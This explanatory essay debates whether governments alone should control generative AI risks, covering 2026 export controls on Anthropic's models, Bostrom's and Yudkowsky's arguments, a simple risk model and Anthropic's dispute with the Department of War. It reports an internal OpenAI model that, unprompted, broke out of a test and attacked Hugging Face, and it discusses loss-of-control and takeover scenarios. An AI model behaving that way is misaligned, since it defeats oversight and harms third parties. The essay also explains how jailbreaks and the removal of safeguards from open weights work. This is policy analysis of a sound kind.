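# Should governments alone control the risks of generative AI?

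## What is the dispute about?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or designs on request. Newer forms, called agents, also carry out tasks by operating other software. Some writers on AI policy hold that the most capable systems could help someone cause mass death or a lasting collapse of essential services. They argue that only governments can prevent such a catastrophe and that governments must therefore control the technology. Their critics answer that companies, researchers, infrastructure operators and citizens, acting independently, can protect a society better than a state can alone. They add that a government with sole control of powerful AI would itself be a danger.

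The question became practical on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round the protections that kept Fable 5 from helping with hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time. Anthropic was already in court against the Department of War over being designated a "supply chain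 risk", as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return on 1 July, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026).

In December the same question arose over encryption. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided" that such decisions belong to it (Ammon News, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*). A US official described something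 closer to a partnership, telling Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that terrible outcomes were less likely as long as the private sector and the government worked together.

States can attempt this kind of control because of how companies build AI. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht points to the industry's dependence on large data centres, heavy investment and government goodwill. Leicht argues that this makes frontier AI much easier to control than encryption software, which governments failed to contain in earlier decades.

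### Models, weights and safeguards

A generative model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, code or images through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts that material well. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call these chips and the data centres that house them "compute". Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

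Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models to themselves, and customers send requests over the internet. These companies can watch for misuse, bar a customer or withdraw a model, which is how Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Leicht notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Publishing weights is irreversible, because an order to the developer does not affect copies that others already have.

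Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances. It expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards broadly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least look for jailbreaks and shut down an attack in progress, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave out the classifiers and train the model to stop refusing. The US government accepted Fable 5 because of its classifiers, and Leicht writes that this approach "will never work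 for open-source models".

### The harms at issue

Most of the argument concerns cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control of an AI system. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, and banks, hospitals and power grids run on software. In biology, the fear is that someone who lacks the expertise to make or spread a pathogen could get that expertise from a model. Researchers call this extra ability "uplift".

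Loss of control means that people cannot stop an AI system from pursuing aims that nobody intended. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect this by default if developers build AI far beyond human ability in the near term, and think it would probably end in human extinction. Leicht gives a much smaller example, in which an internal OpenAI model, without being told to, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

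The difference between misuse and loss of control matters when deciding who should be in charge. Keeping a model away from criminals and terrorists reduces the risk of a deliberate attack, but it doesn't protect against a government losing control of its own system.

Authors also disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) attributes to Anthropic, with some scorn, the view that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Other writers set the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths or at human extinction. A policy that makes sense against one of these dangers may be excessive or useless against another.

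### Three claims that often run together

Someone who says that AI is too dangerous to leave to companies may mean that governments are *necessary*, because nobody will prevent a catastrophe without laws, police, intelligence services and treaties. This view is compatible with a large private role. Anthropic, which wants the state to be able to block unsafe releases, accepts a version of it.

The claim that governments are *sufficient* means that a catastrophe would not happen if they took charge. They would have to be competent, protect the model weights from theft, avoid racing one another and not abuse the AI they control. Barnett and Scher, who are as alarmed about AI as anyone in the debate, do not believe a single state would meet these conditions. They compare several possible futures, including a US national project in which the government races to build advanced AI and establish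 control over its development worldwide. They rate that project's risk of misuse by malicious actors as low, but its risks of loss of control, war and a lasting authoritarian regime as high. For a future much like the present, with private developers and light regulation, they rate misuse and loss of control as high, and war and authoritarianism as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, but they show how someone can fear private AI and still reject a government monopoly.

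The strongest claim is that governments *alone* should hold the technology or decide what happens to it. Even if government control is necessary, it does not follow that governments should have sole control. Armies are necessary for national defence, but states still buy their weapons from private firms and leave much of the protection of buildings and networks to the owners. Few authors defend the claim without qualification. Ackerman comes close by calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that the state should seize from its owners. But even if the US government seized every American AI company, it would not control foreign developers or downloaded models.

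### How far state control can go

At the weak end of government control, the state relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Disclosure rules are firmer because they require developers to report their tests and results, but developers still decide whether to release a model.

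Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review of new AI models. Developers may give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier outline allowed 90 days, and the final text expressly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, who advise Congress, see possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

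Under licensing or pre-release approval, a developer needs the state's permission. A licence lets a company do a certain kind of work, such as running an airline, while an approval lets it sell one product, such as a new medicine. Anthropic says it would accept a government power to block releases under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the June order did not meet this standard. That order went further than refusing permission, because it forced a product off the market days after its release.

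The dispute is also about who should own AI companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguishes "soft" nationalisation, in which the state takes shares or part of the profits, from "hard" nationalisation, in which it owns the companies outright. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. Ackerman wants hard nationalisation, and told readers who mistook the proposal for a bailout that it meant expropriation (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026).

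The most restrictive position is prohibition. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and eventually to use it to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Governments would make the decisions under such a halt, but they would not keep the technology for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also backs a global pause, provided China takes part, according to Euronews' *Should governments, not AI firms, decide how to handle AI risks?* (2026).

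A measure can be voluntary in law and still put pressure on companies. Leicht argues that once security officials see every new model first, they can delay a release by taking longer over their tests. Leicht also argues that companies will go along with a "voluntary" process because they fear something worse.

### The two sides

Supporters of strong state control have little in common politically. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom base their arguments on the destructive power that technology may make available, and Barnett and Scher share much of that reasoning. Ackerman, writing from the American left, opposes the industry's "oligarchs". In Asia, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have proposed nationalising parts of the industry, a proposal that Khanna (2026) tries to rebut in *Who should own AI?*.

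Among the opponents, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, promotes d/acc, a programme for speeding up defensive technologies that do not give central authorities more power. Thierer objects to nationalisation on economic and civil-liberties grounds, as do Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech foundation, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI. Khanna wants the state to act as a referee. Leicht, whose position is between the two camps, expects governments to increase their control and hopes to divide the resulting power among civilian agencies, legislators and independent evaluators.

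### What experts expect by 2030

How much control is justified depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how likely one is. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

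The researchers divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, and the experts rated those they had relevant knowledge of. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm of similar weight, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the rounded average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

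| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, through misuse or accident | 22% | 12% |
| Deliberate use in weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI systems with misaligned goals | 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10 percent. With mitigation, five stayed above that level: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5 percent.

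These figures record what a group of specialists believed in late 2025. They help compare one risk with another and show that serious concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, but they are probably too high as forecasts. Only a fifth of the 826 people invited by the researchers and their contacts took part, and other participants volunteered, so worried people may be over-represented. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts rated extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled forecasters did. The estimates also depend on the threshold used, which a $100 billion loss with no deaths would meet. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could fall under several headings.

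The study gives only indirect evidence on the choice between governments and other defenders. Its mitigation scenario was one sentence that covered organisations and governments together, each expert could imagine a different set of policies, and the researchers did not ask which measures would work. The fall from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks therefore does not measure what state control would achieve. When Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for dealing with the risks, the panel gave similarly high ratings to the developers of general-purpose AI and to a group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts also thought that a catastrophic concentration of power, defined broadly enough to include both companies and states, was almost as likely as a catastrophic attack.

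## Why might only governments be able to prevent a catastrophe?

The main argument that only governments can prevent a catastrophe does not depend on any special trust in governments. It starts from the damage that one holder of a technology could do to everyone else, and it has five steps:

1. One person, group or company can use the technology to harm everyone.
2. If enough people hold it, one of them will cause that harm, deliberately or by accident.
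3. Defenders cannot stop every attempt.
4. Preventing a catastrophe therefore means restricting access to the technology everywhere.
5. Only states can compel people everywhere to accept such a restriction.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives most of the reasoning behind the first four steps. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes a similar case about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and concludes that states must ban everyone, including themselves, from building it. Other writers conclude that a few governments should keep the technology and deny it to the rest of the world. The five steps do not show which of these policies is better.

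### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

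Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A US ban on nuclear physics would have led the excluded physicists to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Once bombs began destroying cities, governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but enforcing this would have required informers, frequent house raids and continuous monitoring.

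Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

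He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 percent is about 1.2 billion people, more than a thousand times the death toll that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic.

A weapon can meet this threshold without being able to kill everyone at once. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the team could instead spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Bombs that anyone could make at home would also meet the threshold, because hundreds of people might each destroy a city without coordinating.

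For the second step, he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He hasn't measured this figure, but he points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Threats of punishment would not stop people who accept their own destruction.

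Bostrom also describes dangers that don't involve lone attackers. A technology might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, as nuclear weapons would have done if missile submarines had been easy to find. It might reward millions of people for small harmful acts that add up to a disaster, or it might destroy the world in an experiment that everyone thought safe. Taking a technology away from private holders doesn't reduce the temptation to strike first, because that temptation falls on governments. Bostrom includes in this group a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a rival who accepts more risk.

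#### The remedies

Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world and finds most of them too weak. Ending all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster. Secrecy doesn't work if other people can rediscover the idea, nor does controlling materials that are available everywhere. Making people less destructive helps little, because a single remaining attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe with the worst technologies. He guesses that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization if they could would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

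The two remaining remedies are preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. Global governance matters because one state that failed to police its own population could endanger all the others. As an example of such policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. Bostrom says governments might have to build it in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

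Bostrom's argument is conditional, though some readers take it as a proposal. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a bad regime might never let anyone try an alternative. For now, he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

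### Yudkowsky's case for a ban

In Yudkowsky's account, the catastrophe comes from developers who mean no harm but build a superintelligence and lose control of it. They do not understand how a model's weights produce its behaviour, so methods that control weaker systems may fail on a stronger one. Engineers usually learn from such failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone.

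Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence requires a treaty because it could kill people on the other side of the planet. By default, he would leave a product that endangers only informed customers to those customers, and would let cities or countries make their own rules for one that harms bystanders, such as cigarettes. But a ban on superintelligence in one country would not protect its people from a data centre in Iceland. Closing 5 percent of AI research would delay the disaster slightly without saving 5 percent of the victims. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to reject private violence against AI companies, because other researchers and firms would carry on the work.

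He wants governments to gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published a detailed version of this plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, but let people go on using current, safe AI applications. The agreement relies on verification because the parties would not trust one another.

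The ban would bind governments as well as companies. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he thinks the other powers should first demand that it shut the site down and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. He wants them to say so in advance, because wars have started when one side misread another's warnings. He therefore thinks governments are necessary to prohibit anyone, including other governments, from building superintelligence.

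Yudkowsky denies that a ban requires a worldwide tyranny. He notes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons, yet treaties and cooperation between hostile powers greatly slowed their spread. This precedent shows that rivals can enforce limits on a technology they both fear. But nine states have nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky thinks even one superintelligence would be too many, so the precedent is less reassuring about how reliable such limits would be.

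The whole case depends on his claim about control, which Barnett and Scher share. A reader who thinks developers could learn to control such a system, or recover from early failures, has much less reason to accept a worldwide ban.

### The case for a monopoly

An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, extends the argument towards government ownership. A weapon is offence-dominant when defending against it is impossible or prohibitively expensive. The essay predicts that advanced AI will make such weapons cheap, and that training a given level of AI will keep getting cheaper as methods improve. The longer governments waited, the more people they would have to watch, until a few individuals could threaten everyone.

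In the essay's scenario, the United States and China nationalise the first laboratories that build superintelligence. They then agree to keep its military uses from everyone else, perhaps by taking over the whole AI supply chain. The public could still use AI for purposes such as developing medicines, but only versions that the authorities had altered or monitored to prevent weapons design. According to the essay, mutual deterrence could not replace these controls because it breaks down as the number of armed parties grows.

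The essay therefore rejects d/acc, Buterin's programme of decentralised defensive technology, as unworkable. Defenders may stop some weapons, but they would have to stop them all. An attacker can look for the least protected target or release two pandemics at once. Even if monitoring sewage for pathogens and screening DNA orders stopped ordinary outbreaks, they might fail against mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. The essay also claims that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats, while the cost of attack grows only in proportion to it, but offers no data or model to support this.

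The essay expresses surprisingly little concern about the danger of the monopoly itself. It argues that superintelligence would create so much wealth that a few rulers with even a slight concern for others could give everyone a good life. Rulers who cared could threaten retaliation against any who tried to take that away. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) reaches a similar conclusion and puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 percent. It also argues that broad access to AI able to design new weapons would probably be unstable.

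### The argument in numbers

A simple model shows why the number of holders matters so much. Let *N* be the number of people who hold the technology, *p* the chance that any one of them attempts a catastrophe in a given year, and *d* the share of attempts that defenders stop. One holder then causes a catastrophe with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The chance that this holder causes none is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). If the holders are independent, multiplying that number by itself *N* times gives the chance of a year without a catastrophe. Subtracting the result from one gives the yearly risk:

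**Yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*N***

The table sets *p*, a yearly rate of attempts, at one in a million. Bostrom's figure is similar, but it measures the share of people who belong to the apocalyptic residual.

| Holders (*N*) | Attempts that defenders stop (*d*) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0% | 63% |
| 1 million | 99% | 1% |
| 10 million | 99% | 9.5% |
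| 100 million | 99% | 63% |

A million holders produce one attempt a year on average. The risk in a given year is 63 percent rather than 100 percent because some years have no attempt and others have several. Stopping 99 percent of attempts lowers the risk to about 1 percent, but a hundredfold increase in holders raises it back to 63 percent.

*N* is the number of people who can use the technology, so a state monopoly does not automatically belong in the top row. Bostrom cites evidence that US commanders delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down during part of the Cold War. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. If 10,000 officials and engineers had access to a catastrophic AI capability, and each was as dangerous as an average member of the public, the risk would be about 1 percent a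 year even if no one outside government had access. Vetting should lower *p* for such a group but won't reduce it to zero.

#### The risk from the state

A state with a monopoly could cause the catastrophe itself, through war, an accident or the abuse of its power. The argument for a monopoly tends to omit this risk. If its yearly chance is *s*, the total risk under a monopoly is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*N*. With ten holders and *s* at 1 percent, the total is almost exactly 1 percent, about the same as with a million holders when defenders stop 99 percent of attempts.

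For small risks, the two arrangements are equally safe when *s* is about *Np*(1 − *d*). With a million holders and *p* at one in a million, *d* must then be about 1 − *s*. If the state has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, dispersed defenders have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts to do as well. If they stop only 90 percent, their risk is 9.5 percent, and a monopoly with *s* at 1 percent is much safer. The choice thus depends on *d* and *s*, which the model does not estimate. Evidence about *d* has to come from fields such as computer security and biology, and evidence about *s* from how governments have handled other dangerous technologies.

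Governments can cause disasters even without a monopoly, so *s* should include only the danger that a monopoly adds. The risk grows if several states share the monopoly: nine independent states with a risk of 1 percent a year each would produce a combined risk of 8.6 percent a year. It also accumulates over time. A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 39 percent over fifty years, so neither of the two arrangements that break even at that level is safe. The estimate of 1 to 10 percent in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is for the outcome as a whole, so even its upper end, spread over fifty years, would be only about 0.2 percent a year.

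Yudkowsky's position corresponds to a very different value of *p*. Suppose that any project to build superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of losing control of it in a given year, and that nobody can stop the system afterwards. The risk would then be 99.9 percent with ten projects, and still 50 percent with a single government project. Under these assumptions, limiting development to one government is not nearly enough, so Yudkowsky wants nobody to build superintelligence.

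#### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that one attempt has no effect on the next and that defenders do equally well against each. The two simultaneous pandemics in the forum essay would violate this assumption, because hospitals and laboratories would have to deal with both at once. Suppose defenders stop 99 percent of attempts in years with only one attempt, but only half in years with two or more. With a million holders, about 26 percent of years would have two or more attempts, and the yearly risk would rise from 1 percent to about 21 percent.

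Other links between attempts could make the formula misleading. A spectacular attack may inspire imitators, which raises *p* after the first success. A single technique that defeats the safeguards on every copy of a model lowers *d* for all holders at once. But a failed attack can show defenders which weakness to fix before anyone tries again.

### Which steps the critics reject

#### Can one actor harm everyone?

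The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the killing power of weapons through history. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle is about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

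Kelly's claim looks too strong, since one person with an automatic rifle can kill far more people than one with a sword. Sandberg's finding is better evidence against a steady rise in danger, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because uplift might remove the need for a large expert team.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), gives a reason not to rely on past trends. Admiral William Leahy, a senior US commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen observes that, without modern physics, it seems absurd that bringing two inert pieces of metal together quickly could destroy a city. He asks whether there are other, undiscovered "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for immense destruction. He does not claim that they exist, but argues that the opposite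 view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, also needs a defence and rarely gets one.

Hanson has a second objection, which applies even if such weapons are possible. He fears that extreme scenarios will make bad policy, much as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that more government might prevent, someone can imagine another that it might cause. In the model's terms, he is asking people to examine *s* as carefully as *p*. He would prefer to improve how governments work, so that societies can get more of the benefits with fewer of the dangers.

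#### Does the number of attackers stay the same?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković questions whether the apocalyptic residual is a fixed group, since repression may enlarge it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance and policing drift towards totalitarianism, they could radicalise more people and so make still more surveillance necessary. In the model, *p* would then depend on who is in control, and a regime that reduced *N* might also raise *p*.

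A novel can illustrate this vividly but is poor evidence of how often it happens, and Ćirković calls for research on it. He presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's remedies. Besides efforts against totalitarianism and radicalisation, he wants researchers to map possible technologies so that they can find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them.

#### Must defence fail?

Advocates of rapid technological progress reject the claim that defenders cannot keep up. They expect dangerous inventions to have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immunity could limit an engineered pandemic. The outcome would depend on relative cost, so defenders might win if a vaccine cost one dollar a dose and each infection cost an attacker five dollars. On this view, a government that slows research across a whole field may delay the antidote as much as the weapon.

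However, an antidote has to be deployed, not just designed. A vaccine must reach billions of people in time, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. Bostrom could also accept much of the argument, because his definition of a black ball excludes technologies that cheap defences neutralise, and he too favours speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. The disagreement is over whether *every* cheap and devastating technology has a cheap antidote that arrives soon enough, and nobody can establish that in advance.

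Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because it is largely a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay. He suggests new financial instruments or taxes on technologies that impose risks on others. If he is right, even decentralised defence by private actors may need some government funding.

#### Would a state with the power use it well?

Many critics who accept that some restriction is needed still doubt that a powerful state would impose it. Governments often increase harms they could reduce, as when they subsidise fossil fuels. A world authority might need nuclear weapons and AI surveillance to stay in power, and it would have reasons to suppress any invention that threatened its rule, even a protective one. Such an authority could satisfy every step of the argument from harm and still cause a catastrophe.

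Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously, but he is not convinced that Bostrom's remedy would be worth its drawbacks and suspects that there are alternatives. He explores "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would detect catastrophic threats under very strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. Outside oversight and a division of the work among bodies with different motives might prevent the worst abuses. Bostrom mentions a similar design, in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, but neither he nor Nielsen shows how to build such a system.

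A commenter under the forum essay goes further and argues that dispersed power protects the weak. On this view, people with power often enjoy dominating others, so a little goodwill among rulers is not reliable protection. The commenter thinks ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. Their economic usefulness did not protect them, since slaves can also do valuable work, such as mining diamonds. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government from foreign attack, but its citizens have no comparable way to threaten that government. The commenter also thinks that a handful of people will never be able to *defeat* the strongest powers, but that it is good that they can *harm* them.

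The comment's history is doubtful, since China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy for another thousand years. The argument also requires weapons strong enough to frighten a government but too weak to devastate a society. A rifle fits that description, but a contagious pathogen does not, because it would kill the people it was supposed to protect. Still, the comment exposes a gap in the case for a government monopoly, which accounts for the danger from everyone the state disarms but assumes that the state won't endanger them afterward.

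Another objection is to the last step, that only states can supply the necessary force. Yudkowsky values state force because citizens can learn the rules and avoid having it used against them. A commenter under his essay agrees that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but argues that states do not always provide it and that others can. In the English Civil War, the commenter argues, Parliament's force was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king was breaking, not because Parliament was already part of the state. Governments that exempt themselves from the rules can also be arbitrary and violent. So even if a ban needs lawful force, that does not settle which institutions have the right to use it.

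## Does the state's monopoly on force extend to AI?

A second argument for government control is that if AI becomes strong enough to decide wars, a company that owns the best models and chooses who may use them could defy the state, however responsible its managers are. This argument does not depend on the threat of terrorism. It drew wide attention in March 2026, after the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) moved against Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models.

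The idea behind the state's monopoly on force goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common ruler live in fear of one another, and escape that condition by submitting to a sovereign. In a 1919 lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force, for example in self-defence, only as far as the state allows. Weber's monopoly is therefore over the right to use force, and he did not claim that a state must own every potential weapon.

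### Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

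In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

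*Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), on the legal blog Dorf on Law, asks why this wording mattered, given that mass surveillance is already unlawful and autonomous weapons would probably violate international law under current conditions. Amodei's public statement, reprinted in technology analyst Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery), gives one answer. The government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. A promise to obey the law would not have ruled out this use of AI.

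Relations worsened after US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to a news report that Thompson quotes, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, who took the official's questions as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had also told the Department that Anthropic had not objected, before the Department took any action.

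On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

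Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and some others six months to make the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That evening OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

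A formal designation followed on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The government later retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Justice Department lawyers said in court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

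#### Two courts, two answers

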